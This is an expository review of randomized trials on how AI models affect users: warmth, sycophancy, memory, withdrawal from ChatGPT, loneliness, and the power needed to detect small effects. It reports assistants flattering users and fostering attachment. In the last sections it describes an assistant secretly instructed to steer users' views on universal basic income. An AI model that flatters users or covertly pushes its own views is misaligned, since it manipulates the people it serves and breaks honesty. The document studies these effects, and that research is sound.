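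In the first conversation, people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3.2 points over those 19 sessions, while ratings of the cold models rose by 0.19 points per session, or about 3.6 points. Slightly more than half of the narrowing therefore came from people getting used to a colder assistant. People rated the warm and cold models equally helpful throughout.

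Kirk and colleagues infer that developers who train on ratings from brief conversations will overestimate how much users value warmth in the long run. This is plausible, and A/B tests could mislead in the same way, since a test that ended after one conversation would have found nearly three times the advantage for warmth that remained at the end of the trial. But the researchers measured how people felt about warmth and did not train any model on their ratings.

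Signs of attachment grew as the pleasure faded. Averaged over the month, people with warm models reported 6.04 points more sadness at the end of each week's conversations. This sadness rose in every group, mostly in the last week, and somewhat faster with warmer models. People with warm models also rated feeling understood by the model 10.34 points higher overall, but this feeling declined in every group, and fastest with the warm models.

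The clearest change in preference was in whether people expected to seek companionship from AI in the future. After four weeks, people assigned to warm models rated themselves 5.83 points more likely to do so (95% interval 3.20 to 8.46, adjusted for their answers before the trial). People who had only one session showed no clear effect of warmth on the same question a month later. Both results measure stated intentions rather than behavior.

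The trial is also a better test of whether people come to want the model more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern, a rise of about 4 percentage points. When warmth is combined with emotional topics, the number falls to 11. The test behind the figure of 23 was one-sided (it looked only for an increase) and gave a p-value of 0.025. A two-sided test would have put the result right at the usual threshold of 0.05.

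Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at moderate warmth (λ = 0.5) and were lower at the warmest setting (λ = 1), perhaps because people feel uneasy when a machine claims to have a life story. The researchers scored 100 models and put the typical assistant released in 2025 at about 0.28, fairly close to the peak. A study comparing only the warmest and coldest models would have underestimated the effect of moderate warmth.

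None of this detectably affected people's emotional or social health. The difference between people assigned to warm and cold models was 0.00 SD for emotional health (−0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 SD for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to rule out anything but a small average benefit or harm over four weeks, though a few people could still have fared much worse than the average.

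Topic had a small effect. People assigned to emotional conversations ended the month with emotional health 0.06 SD worse than those assigned to policy debates. Compared with people who had only one session, the emotional group was about the same and the policy group was better off, so the gap may not mean that emotional conversations did harm. The researchers suggest that these conversations took up time that could have been better spent. That explanation relies on comparing groups from different studies, to which people were not randomly assigned. The published estimate for the policy group also contains an error, because its interval of 0.08 to 0.25 SD is far from centred on the estimate of 0.09 SD.

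### Beliefs about the assistant itself

Warm models changed what people believed about AI in general. After four weeks, people who had talked to one rated AI assistants 11.01 points higher on how conscious they seem and 4.93 points higher on whether they really are conscious, have feelings and know that they exist. Most participants still thought AI is not truly conscious. People with warm models also moved 14.48 points from seeing theirs as a tool towards seeing it as a friend, one of the largest effects in the trial.

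This is influence on a belief in the sense used here, whether or not AIs are conscious. The belief could in turn increase use, since someone who thinks the assistant has feelings might find it harder to stop talking to it.

Among people who had just one session, the warm models had no clear effect on the belief that AI is really conscious (0.88 points). Kirk and colleagues conclude that the shift requires repeated conversations. But the single-session group answered about a month after their conversation, while the others answered on the day of their last one. A belief that rises after any warm conversation and fades within weeks would produce the same pattern. Asking the long-term group again after a month without the model would help distinguish the two explanations.

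### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues came closer to isolating sycophancy. In the fourth of their five studies, they randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant, for three weeks. All three assistants ran on the November 2024 version of GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone and style, and none had access to earlier conversations. People with an assistant had 12 conversations of 7 to 20 turns.

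Participants chose from 16 topics, which the researchers had designed so that uncritical support might do harm. Each involved something possibly unwise that the participant had done or was considering, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. Sycophancy should matter most in these situations, so the effects may be larger than they would be across everything people ask an assistant.

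Every week, participants rated how inclined they were to take personal problems to their assistant and to close friends and family. People still favoured friends and family, but those with the sycophantic assistant did so by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale than those with the neutral one (0.19 SD). The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with their offline social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70 for the neutral group (0.20 SD). That gap is equivalent to about one person in five answering a point lower. Both results narrowly passed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

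Of the four outcomes the researchers had named in advance as primary, only the preference about advice changed. Compared with the neutral assistant, the sycophantic one had no clear effect on how well people felt understood by other humans, their willingness to admit that they might be wrong, or whether they rated themselves above the average person. Social satisfaction was an exploratory outcome, so the evidence for an effect on it is a little weaker. People with the sycophantic assistant did not differ from those with the neutral one in how much time they spent with others or in their emotional well-being.

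For someone like Dana, this would mean seeing her sister as often as before but getting less out of it. A sycophantic assistant might cause this by taking the user's side and leaving her thinking worse of the other person. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment with 1,099 people and found that one conversation with the sycophantic assistant did not make people blame the other person more. A grudge might still build up over 12 conversations.

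The researchers instead favour the explanation that feeling understood by an assistant raises the standard people apply to their friends. They estimate that feeling understood accounts for 59% of the effect on where people seek advice, finding the conversations helpful for 48%, and positive feelings for 34%. These add up to 141%, so they overlap. The researchers randomly assigned the assistant, but not how understood people felt. A person whose friendships were already going badly might both feel more understood by the assistant and become less satisfied with friends. This makes the percentages much less reliable than the effects they are meant to explain. The analysis of minutes in the MIT trial has the same weakness.

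Including a group without an assistant strengthens the design, but that group answered only the first and last surveys. For outcomes tracked weekly, the main comparison is with the neutral assistant, from which the researchers had removed validating language. It is hard to tell from this comparison alone how much the sycophantic assistant lowered people's satisfaction and how much the neutral one raised it.

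The effects on the primary outcomes were not clearly different for people who might be expected to be more vulnerable, such as those who started with fewer social ties, a more agreeable personality or more trust in AI. This is some evidence against the idea that sycophancy affects only a small group of lonely users, although trials of this size are poor at detecting such differences and include few extreme users.

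### What the assistant knows about the user

Kirk and colleagues found that memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) examined this more closely in *Tailored to you*, a trial separate from the persuasion experiments by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues. People discussed relationships with an assistant for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days, and the researchers analysed data from the 992 who completed every session and passed at least one attention check. For one group, the assistant had no information about the user. For the second, it received summaries of the user's earlier conversations, and for the third, it received a profile based on a long survey about the user's personality, habits and life.

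Participants noticed the difference and rated both personalised versions much higher on how well they seemed to know the user. But personalisation had no clear effect on how close people felt to the assistant, how much they said they disclosed, how much they regretted sharing or how many impossible suggestions they accepted from it in a test of over-reliance. The researchers designed the trial to detect effects of 0.30 SD, so it could have missed effects as small as those of sycophancy.

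Most of the changes happened in every group. Over the five days, people felt closer to the assistant and came to see it as more competent and useful. Afterwards, they were more likely to say that it is acceptable to seek friendship from a chatbot or tell it intimate things. Akbulut and colleagues attribute these changes to repeated exposure. That may be right, but all three groups had an assistant, and answering the same questions every day in a study about taking advice from chatbots might also make people more accepting of the practice. Measuring how much of the change would have happened anyway would require a group with no assistant, or with something else to do.

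Akbulut and colleagues report that people's comfort in asking other people for advice fell in the group without personalisation and in the memory group but held steady in the survey group. Random assignment supports the comparison between groups, in which people in the survey group ended up more comfortable asking experts than people without personalisation (0.29 SD). The difference for friends was similar but less certain. The fall itself was measured by comparing answers before and after, and no group went without an assistant, so the study can't show whether using an assistant caused it. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that a profile drawn from a questionnaire makes an assistant seem more like a machine and therefore less like a replacement for a friend.

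Groups in a trial can differ in ways their labels don't suggest. After the first session, people in the memory group were 0.35 SD less inclined to take the assistant's advice than people without personalisation. But the assistant had nothing to remember yet, because there had been no earlier conversations. The only difference between the two versions at that point was that the memory version had instructions on how to personalise its replies. The researchers acknowledge that these instructions may explain the result. The instructions could also have contributed to later differences between the groups.

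### How the designs compare

| Trial | What the researchers assigned | Length | Topics | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Text, neutral voice or engaging voice, and kind of task | 28 days, at least 5 minutes a day | Free for a third of people, set daily for the rest | GPT-4o |
| Kirk and colleagues | Five strengths of relationship-seeking, emotional or policy topics, memory or none | 4 weeks, 5 to 10 minutes each weekday | Chosen from a menu of 25 | Llama-3.1-70B |
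| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic, neutral, challenging or no assistant | 3 weeks, 12 conversations | Chosen from 16 dilemmas | GPT-4o, November 2024 version |
| Akbulut and colleagues | No personalisation, memory or survey profile | 5 days, 15 to 20 minutes a day | One relationship topic set each day | Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the survey profiles |

Newer models have replaced all of those in the table. People will probably react to warmth or agreement from the newer models in somewhat similar ways, since these reactions depend partly on human psychology. The effects are less likely to be the same size, because a newer model may be better at seeming to understand someone, or its developer may have trained it to discourage dependence.

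The trials vary more in length than in the total time participants spent talking to an assistant. The average participant in the MIT trial talked to ChatGPT for about two and a half hours over the month. The total was between 75 and 100 minutes in the five-day trial, and somewhere between 100 minutes and three and a half hours in the trial of warmth. Someone who talks to an assistant for an hour a day would pass any of these totals within four days, so the trials provide little evidence about heavy users. Only the study of sycophancy randomly varied the amount of use, by including people who did not use an assistant at all.

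Assigning conversation topics makes it easier to compare assistants. Otherwise, people with a warm assistant might bring it more personal problems, and the groups would differ in topic as well as in the assistant's manner. But set topics also make the conversations less realistic. A participant who discusses setting boundaries because it is the day's assigned topic may care less about the reply than Dana does after a quarrel with her sister. In the MIT trial, people who could talk about anything spent 6.02 minutes a day talking to the assistant, compared with 4.92 for those given impersonal prompts and 5.12 for those given personal ones, which suggests that set topics held people's interest less.

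Effect sizes from different trials are not directly comparable. Ibrahim and colleagues divided their weekly effects by the spread of people's averages over the study. Akbulut and colleagues divided theirs by the variation their statistical model left unexplained. That variation is usually smaller, so the same difference in answers produces a larger effect size. An effect of 0.2 SD in one trial may therefore be larger or smaller in practice than an effect of 0.2 SD in the other.

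In all four trials, researchers set the assistant's behaviour through a vector, written instructions or a profile of the user. This let them identify the behaviour's effects, but it also means that the behaviour did not come from a company's training on users' approval. If such training moved a deployed assistant from the equivalent of λ = 0 to λ = 0.5, the trial of warmth suggests that users might become more attached to it, keener on AI companionship and slightly more inclined to believe that it is conscious. Surveying users cannot establish whether any company's training has caused such a shift in its assistant; that requires comparing the model before and after the training.

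## Taking the assistant away

Giving people an assistant shows what happens when someone starts using one. Dana has relied on hers for months, so it is more useful to know how it affects her now. Researchers can find out with a withdrawal study, in which they take the assistant away from randomly chosen existing users. Dora Zhao, who led one in 2026, said that many experiments had already covered people just starting to use AI, and that her team wanted to study sustained use (Dolan, 2026, *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*). People who have never used an assistant are also getting harder to find.

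### Starting and stopping

Stopping does not simply reverse the effects of starting. Suppose Dana would score 2.0 for loneliness if she had never used an assistant, scores 2.4 now, and would score 2.3 after two weeks without it. The total effect of her use has two parts:

total effect = effect that ends when she stops + effect that remains

2.4 − 2.0 = (2.4 − 2.3) + (2.3 − 2.0)

A two-week withdrawal study would find only the first part, 0.1 points. The other 0.3 might come from friends who gave up calling her in the spring and won't start again just because she has closed an account. A small result from a withdrawal study therefore doesn't show that the total effect is small.

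Taking the assistant away can also cause problems. If a coffee drinker gets a headache on the first day without coffee, that isn't evidence that coffee prevents headaches in people who never drink it. Similarly, if Dana's mood sank because her work suddenly took twice as long, it would look as if the assistant had been improving her mood.

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea to go without language models for four working days. Participants were frustrated by how long things took, and some dropped tasks or put them off until they could use AI again. People can't postpone work indefinitely, so a longer withdrawal might have quite different effects.

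Experiments that add AI use measure something different from experiments that take it away. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the experiment followed more than 12,000 people. The extra conversations made people lonelier and led them to eat more dinners alone. This is evidence about the effect of adding a personal use that many participants might never have chosen, but it doesn't show how their existing use affected them.

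### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues took their design from Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*. That study paid some users to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and a comparison group to deactivate theirs for only the first, so that everyone would feel part of a study about quitting.

Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. The bonus for abstaining throughout was $80 in the 14-day group and $5.71 in the one-day group.

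About 84% of participants said they used AI most often for productivity. Only 3.2% of the topics in participants' past conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection.

The table shows how much more the two-week group changed than the one-day group, in standard deviations. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the longer break had no effect.

| Outcome | Difference | p-value |
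|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 | 0.016 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| Frequency of contact in person | +0.18 | 0.019 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | 0.053 |
| Social interactions per day | +0.15 | 0.007 |
| Time spent socialising per day | +0.13 | 0.077 |
| Time spent working per day | −0.05 | 0.576 |

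The longer break had no detectable effect on emotional state or general psychological well-being. The fall in loneliness was small, as a drop of 0.10 SD would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile. The differences in daily contact and time spent socialising grew over the two weeks, so a longer break might have had a larger effect.

Loneliness was still lower two weeks after people were free to use AI again. The reduction appeared to grow from 0.10 to 0.16 SD, but this may be noise. Assuming two-sided tests, the p-values imply 95% intervals of roughly −0.19 to −0.01 for the first estimate and −0.30 to −0.03 for the second. The first is also an average over several surveys, while the second comes from a single survey that fewer people answered.

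### How firm the result is

The researchers planned a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.30 SD, three times what they found. Using several surveys per person made the main estimate more precise than a single comparison would have been. Still, if the true effect is 0.10 SD, a study this precise would reach the usual significance threshold only about 60% of the time. Such studies tend to overestimate the effects they do detect, because estimates that come out low by chance don't reach significance. The main analysis also departed from the preregistered one, which would have used only the first and last surveys. A check closer to the original plan gave effects of similar size and direction.

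Uneven dropout is a more serious concern. In the two-week group, 86% completed the survey at the end of the break, compared with 74% in the one-day group. Perhaps people with little money at stake lost interest. Only 442 of the original 625 answered the later follow-up, 233 from the two-week group and 209 from the one-day group.

A rough calculation shows how much damage the dropout could have done. Suppose the extra people who left the one-day group would have stayed if they had been assigned to two weeks. They make up 12 of every 86 people who should be in the comparison, or about 14%. To produce the whole 0.10 SD difference, their loneliness would have to have fallen by about 0.7 SD more than that of the people who stayed:

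0.10 / 0.14 ≈ 0.7

That seems unlikely over two weeks. But it is quite possible that their loneliness fell by 0.2 SD more, in which case they would account for more than a quarter of the effect.

Among those in the two-week group who completed the final survey, 81% abstained fully. If the other 19% had used AI as normal, the effect on those who complied would be about 0.10 / 0.81 = 0.12 SD. A single message counted as a violation, so many of the 19% probably abstained most of the time, and the real effect should be closer to 0.10 SD.

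### Replaced company

Zhao and colleagues think the assistant had been replacing contact with other people. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe instead of calling her mother misses the rest of their conversation. In the two-week group, 7.7% of the written answers about social life described turning to people for help or interaction the participant would otherwise have sought from AI. Another 42.3% reported little or no change. Zhang and colleagues had found that heavier Character.AI users spent less time with people in person, but Zhao and colleagues assigned participants at random, which provides evidence that giving up AI increased contact.

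The diary study by Oh and colleagues suggests why people might avoid asking each other for help. Participants worried about bothering others, and one feared being called a "finger princess" or "finger prince", Korean slang for people who ask things they could easily look up. Without AI, some did ask other people, and two found the human help better. The study had only ten participants and no comparison group, so it can't show how common this is.

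If loneliness fell because the assistant had been replacing contact with other people, then the assistant affected users' feelings without influencing them in the sense used here, and what it said may not have mattered. A bland assistant with no training on approval might have had the same effect if it was good at finding recipes. Anyone who finds that an assistant makes users lonelier therefore has to rule out this explanation before attributing the effect to learned behaviour.

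The evidence for displacement is incomplete, however. If the assistant makes people lonelier by replacing human company, the break should have reduced loneliness most among its heaviest users. Yet the effect on loneliness did not vary with daily use (interaction coefficient 0.002, p = 0.965). Loneliness did fall more among people who had had their accounts longer (−0.109, p = 0.021).

Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time. That would fit the pattern, since someone who uses an assistant for only 20 minutes a day might still have stopped asking colleagues anything. But selection could also explain it, since people who signed up early and stayed may have more friends to turn to than newer users. Daily use was also self-reported, which would make a real relationship harder to see.

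The researchers also estimated how much of the final effect on loneliness was explained by people's social lives one week into the break. More time socialising accounted for −0.025 SD, and greater satisfaction with social interactions for −0.054 SD. These estimates are weak because people's social lives were not randomly assigned, but the larger one is for satisfaction, so the assistant's manner could matter. Ibrahim and colleagues found that a sycophantic assistant lowered users' satisfaction with other people without reducing the time they spent with them.

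Evidence from online communities is mixed too. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared communities whose questions a model could answer directly with control communities. After ChatGPT's launch, monthly posts in the first group rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the controls, and the 95% interval excluded a fall of more than 3.4%. Other researchers have reported a 25% decline on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Reddit posts are a poor guide to whether people still ask family for help, but the result is evidence against assuming that AI replaces human help everywhere.

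A three-way trial could help distinguish the explanations. Researchers would randomly assign existing users to keep their usual assistant, switch to an equally capable version without the suspected behaviour, or go without an assistant. If loneliness fell only in the group without assistants, the suspected behaviour would probably not be the cause. If it fell equally in that group and the group that switched, the behaviour would be the likely cause. Even then, the behaviour might increase loneliness by replacing human company. For example, an assistant that had learned to end every reply by offering more help could keep a user from asking other people, and training would then be part of the cause.

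### A peer, a chatbot or a journal

The effect of talking to an assistant depends on what a person would otherwise have done with the time. In a trial by Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia, a chatbot relieved loneliness no better than a journal did. The trial followed 296 first-semester students for two weeks, according to the university's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). One group wrote one sentence a day in a journal, another talked to a supportive bot called Sam, and the rest texted another first-year student. All three groups completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale before the trial and on day 15.

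Loneliness fell by about 9% among the students who texted a peer, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students felt less negative after chatting with the chatbot Sam than after journaling, but not less lonely. Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of expressed empathy doesn't explain the result. Li suggests that people also need the chance to care for someone else.

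Students who used the chatbot, Sam, also had a daily routine, put their day into words and hoped the exercise would help. The journal group shared some of these influences, so comparing the two groups comes closer to isolating Sam's effect than a comparison with students who did nothing would. But the journal group wrote only one sentence a day, which takes much less time than the eight to ten messages a day that *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports for the other two groups.

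A comparison activity can also hide a benefit that it shares with the chatbot. Loneliness did not fall in either the Sam group or the journal group, but first-semester students might have become lonelier without either activity. Only a fourth group that did nothing could show whether both activities prevented this. The experiment by Fréget and colleagues had a control group that carried on as usual but no comparison activity, so part of the harm could have come from having to dwell on personal matters every day, whether with an AI or on paper.

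The peer group shows what someone might lose when a chatbot replaces another person. It may overstate the loss, because the pairs had met briefly in person beforehand and a third of them exchanged contact details at the end. They gained an acquaintance on campus as well as a daily chat. Most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with, and Dunn notes that a chatbot might be more useful to isolated people, such as some elderly adults, who have fewer chances to meet anyone.

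### Who stops, and what they do instead

Withdrawal studies recruit people who are willing to stop. Everyone in the trial by Zhao and colleagues had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. The trial therefore missed people who would demand $500, who may be the ones a study of dependence most needs. The offer may also have attracted people who already wanted to cut down. Researchers could ask users how much money they would need to stop, then pay some of those with high prices to take part. The price would also be a useful measure of preference, especially if it fell after the break.

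Participants also know whether they have given up AI. The one-day break makes the purpose of the study harder to guess, but people who have just gone two weeks without ChatGPT may expect to have become more sociable and answer accordingly. The study found no effect on emotional state, which is some reassurance, since people trying to please the researchers would probably have claimed to be happier as well.

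At the follow-up, the two-week group reported spending much less time on AI than the one-day group (−0.43 SD), but ChatGPT records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference. The records are too imprecise to rule out a real reduction, but the mismatch is a further concern because the main results on loneliness and social contact rely entirely on self-reports.

Self-reports can also mislead about what people do with the time they save. In an earlier Facebook experiment, participants' own accounts suggested a larger shift to offline activities than Allcott and colleagues found when they tracked people's phones. About three-quarters of the time freed from Facebook went to other apps, as did all of the time freed from Instagram. Zhao and colleagues did not track phones. Some of their participants credited their better social lives to spending less time on their devices,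 but giving up a video app might have had the same effect. A comparison group that gave up some other app for two weeks would test this, much as the journal did in the student trial. Participants could also get around the block by opening Claude on a phone, and the researchers would find out only if the participants admitted it.

Finally, a trial that blocks every assistant measures only their combined effect. It can't separate the effects of ChatGPT from those of Claude, or the effects of recipe searches from those of memory, voice and flattery. Trials that vary one behaviour at a time can isolate that behaviour's effect. People also lose models they never agreed to give up when companies update or retire them, though another model usually replaces the old one.

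## How small a change in belief a study can detect

When a trial finds no effect, either the assistant influenced nobody or the trial was too small to detect its influence. Researchers usually can't tell which, because they don't know in advance how much influence there was to find. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) addressed this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* by introducing influence deliberately. They built an assistant, secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on one policy, then checked whether those users had changed their minds.

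### A planted influence

The researchers emailed registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and offered them an assistant, running on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5, with web search, voice and the other usual features. After people had used it for four weeks to get comfortable with it, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks. The covert group (1,422 people) got the assistant with the hidden instruction. The control group (1,106) kept the ordinary assistant. The remaining 632 also kept the ordinary assistant, but in the final survey they had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

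The policy was universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone, whether or not they work. The assistant was instructed to argue for UBI with people who had opposed it and against UBI with people who had supported it. It was to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted. The researchers chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and because it can be raised in ordinary conversations about jobs and money.

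Even so, the assistant had few chances to bring up UBI. After five weeks, it had mentioned UBI to only a third of the covert group. The researchers then added an economics news story and some suggested economic topics to everyone's home screen, and the share reached 60% by the end. Over the whole period, the assistant raised UBI in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, or roughly twice per person.

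Eight weeks of the covert campaign moved people 0.034 SD towards the side the assistant had argued (95% interval −0.000 to 0.069), or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved people 0.36 SD, about ten times as far. The researchers also treated one question as a yes-or-no vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month. The open conversation shifted that vote by 21 percentage points. The covert campaign shifted it by 1 point, which they could not distinguish from zero (−1.6 to 3.7).

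The study barely detected the influence. The p-value of 0.025 comes from a one-sided test that the researchers had registered in advance. That test is easy to defend because they wrote the instruction and knew which way it pushed. Someone who didn't know the direction would have needed a two-sided test, with a p-value of about 0.05. The seven weekly surveys during treatment, which asked only one of the three UBI questions, gave estimates between −0.020 and 0.023 SD, none distinguishable from zero. Anyone who had only those surveys would probably have concluded that the assistant wasn't influencing users' views on UBI.

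### How many people it takes

J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide from a research network that runs randomized trials, gives a formula for the number of people a trial needs. With two equal groups, the usual 5% threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, it comes to:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / effect² ≈ 15.7 / effect²

A study comparing two equal groups needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² people per group, where d is the effect in standard deviations (SD). An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and the extra 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of reaching that threshold. Because the formula divides by the square of the effect, an effect half as large needs four times as many people. An effect of 0.034 SD needs about 13,600 people per group.

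Velez and colleagues had nowhere near that many. They compared 1,154 people in the covert group with 1,412 in the other two groups, all of whom had used an ordinary assistant up to that point. With groups of this size and no other information, the standard error would be:

√(1/1,154 + 1/1,412) ≈ 0.040 SD

The reported standard error is 0.018, so the remaining variance is (0.018 / 0.040)², or about a fifth of the original. People's earlier answers and the other covariates must therefore have removed about four fifths of the variance, which reduces the number of people needed per group from 13,600 to about 2,800.

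This works because most of the differences between people's views on UBI at the end were already there at the start. Subtracting what the earlier answers predict leaves much less variance, which makes a small shift easier to detect. Innovations for Poverty Action, which also runs trials, advises that measuring the outcome beforehand is the most effective way to reduce the remaining variance, and that other covariates add little.

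Asking several times beforehand helps more than asking once. Suppose any two of a person's answers about UBI have a correlation of 0.7. Adjusting for one earlier answer would then remove about 61% of the variance in the final three-question score. Adjusting for the average of six earlier answers would remove about 82%, close to what Velez and colleagues achieved with six earlier measures. The four weeks of settling in helped build trust and also gave the researchers time to collect those earlier answers.

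The table shows how quickly the numbers grow. The last column assumes earlier answers as informative as those in the UBI study.

| Effect (SD) | Example | People per group, no earlier answers | People per group, with earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | One open conversation about UBI | 120 | 25 |
| 0.20 | Three weeks of sycophancy on social satisfaction, in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues | 390 | 80 |
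| 0.10 | Two weeks without AI on loneliness | 1,570 | 320 |
| 0.034 | Eight weeks of covert argument about UBI | 13,600 | 2,800 |
| 0.01 | An effect a third as large again | 157,000 | 32,000 |

The last column is too optimistic for moods. Moods vary more from week to week than political views do, so earlier answers predict them less well.

If the true effect was exactly 0.034 SD, a repeat of this study with the same precision would detect it about 60% of the time with a one-sided test and 47% with a two-sided one. Turning answers into votes reduces precision, because it discards the difference between mild and strong support. The standard error on the vote was 1.36 percentage points, which is at least 0.027 SD because yes-or-no answers have an SD of at most 50 points. Matching the precision of the full score would take more than twice as many people.

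Unlike an outside investigator, the researchers also knew the topic and which side the assistant had argued to each participant. If someone had only compared average support for UBI between the groups, most of the movement would have cancelled out, because opponents moved about 0.057 SD towards UBI, supporters moved about 0.022 SD away from it, and there were more supporters. The average would have risen by roughly 0.007 SD. Detecting that takes over 60,000 people per group, even with the same earlier answers.

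Not knowing the topic in advance increases the required sample size by less. An investigator who tested 50 topics and corrected for the number of tests would need a little over twice as many people to detect the same effect on any one of them. Companies with hundreds of millions of users could reach any of these sample sizes, though academic groups probably couldn't. The companies would still have to persuade tens of thousands of people to answer questions about politics before and after.

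### From assignment to exposure

The figure of 0.034 SD is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes the many people who never heard the argument. Comparing those who heard it with those who didn't would bring selection back. The complier effect avoids this by using the random assignment as an instrument, as in the example of the preselected warm model:

complier effect = difference in attitudes / difference in the share who heard the argument = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

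Velez and colleagues report an effect of 0.068 SD (0.000 to 0.136), less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

The denominator, 0.51, is based only on people who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side. Among people who answered the final survey, the share who had such a conversation was 51 percentage points higher in the covert group. The assistant mentioned UBI to 60% of the covert group, but some of those mentions were neutral or hedged. Dividing by 60% would have given about 0.057 SD.

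The calculation assumes that the hidden instruction changed people's views only through conversations that counted. If the hedged mentions also changed a few people's views, 0.068 is slightly too high. The calculation also assumes that the instruction didn't stop anyone from hearing an argument the ordinary assistant would have given them, which is a safe assumption because only about 1% of people in the other groups heard one.

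Dividing by 0.51 makes the estimate larger but no more certain, because the standard error grows by the same factor. The number of people needed still rises with the inverse square of the exposure rate, as David McKenzie explains in the World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited*. If half the group is exposed, a trial needs 4 times as many people as it would with full exposure, and if a tenth is exposed, 100 times as many. Suppose only 5% of users raised the topic and each of them moved by 0.068 SD. The average effect would be 0.0034 SD, and a trial would need about 280,000 people per group, even if their earlier answers predicted their later ones well.

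McKenzie adds that the penalty is smaller if the people exposed are also the ones who respond most. This could well happen with an assistant, as long as exposure is not extremely rare. For example, someone afraid of losing her job might both talk about it more and be more open to a guaranteed income.

### Weak persuasion or rare persuasion

Velez and colleagues conclude that covert persuasion is weak because the assistant rarely has a chance to raise the topic, and because a passing remark has little effect even when people encounter it. The evidence for the first reason is very good. They chose a topic that could be raised in many conversations, universal basic income, paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, and changed the home screen halfway through, but 40% of the covert group still never encountered the topic.

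The second reason is weaker. To predict who would offer the most openings for persuasion, the researchers took each person's conversations from before the treatment and replayed them with the hidden instruction. The third of people with the most predicted openings went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, against 0.78 for the third with the fewest, yet they were no more persuaded. If every persuasive conversation had an equal effect, the gap between those two groups should have been only about 0.03 SD. The researchers' test would almost certainly have missed a gap that small, since it corresponds to a slope of roughly 0.014 in the test's units and the standard error was 0.021.

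Timing also matters when comparing 0.068 with 0.36. People answered the questions minutes after the open conversation, while the covert remarks could be weeks old. About a quarter of respondents had a conversation that gave an opening for UBI within 24 hours of the final survey. Among them the complier effect was 0.14 SD, about two fifths of that of the open conversation. This is consistent with persuasion fading over time, but it is only suggestive because the researchers chose the subgroup after seeing the results.

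A pilot on the same platform gives a better idea of how fast such effects fade. In the third week, before the UBI treatment, the researchers randomly gave people's assistants a hidden instruction either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. They then paid people to discuss social media. The one-sided instruction moved opinion by 0.17 SD. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10 SD, and after about nine weeks it was 0.03 SD and no longer distinguishable from zero.

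A hidden instruction can change people's beliefs when the topic is certain to come up, but the change may mostly disappear within a couple of months. If the effect of the open conversation faded at the same rate, it would be about 0.06 SD after nine weeks. Nobody knows whether it did, because the researchers cancelled a second survey, planned for four weeks after the first, when they saw how small the covert effect was.

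The remaining difference probably comes from how much the assistant said about UBI. The sentences naming it totaled 54 words in a typical covert conversation and 212 in the open conversation, where the user had come to discuss UBI.

Velez and colleagues acknowledge that their study could overstate or understate how much an assistant would shift beliefs in ordinary use. Changing people's minds is easier on UBI than on abortion or immigration, where most Americans have already formed an opinion. The payments and the new home screen also created more opportunities for persuasion than ordinary use would. But a company less worried about discovery could have the assistant argue longer and more often. To keep the wording restrained, the study had a second model check each mention of UBI, and if one in a closing paragraph looked forced, the system deleted the paragraph before the user saw it. Participants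 had also agreed to a study in which they might encounter persuasive information, which may have made them warier.

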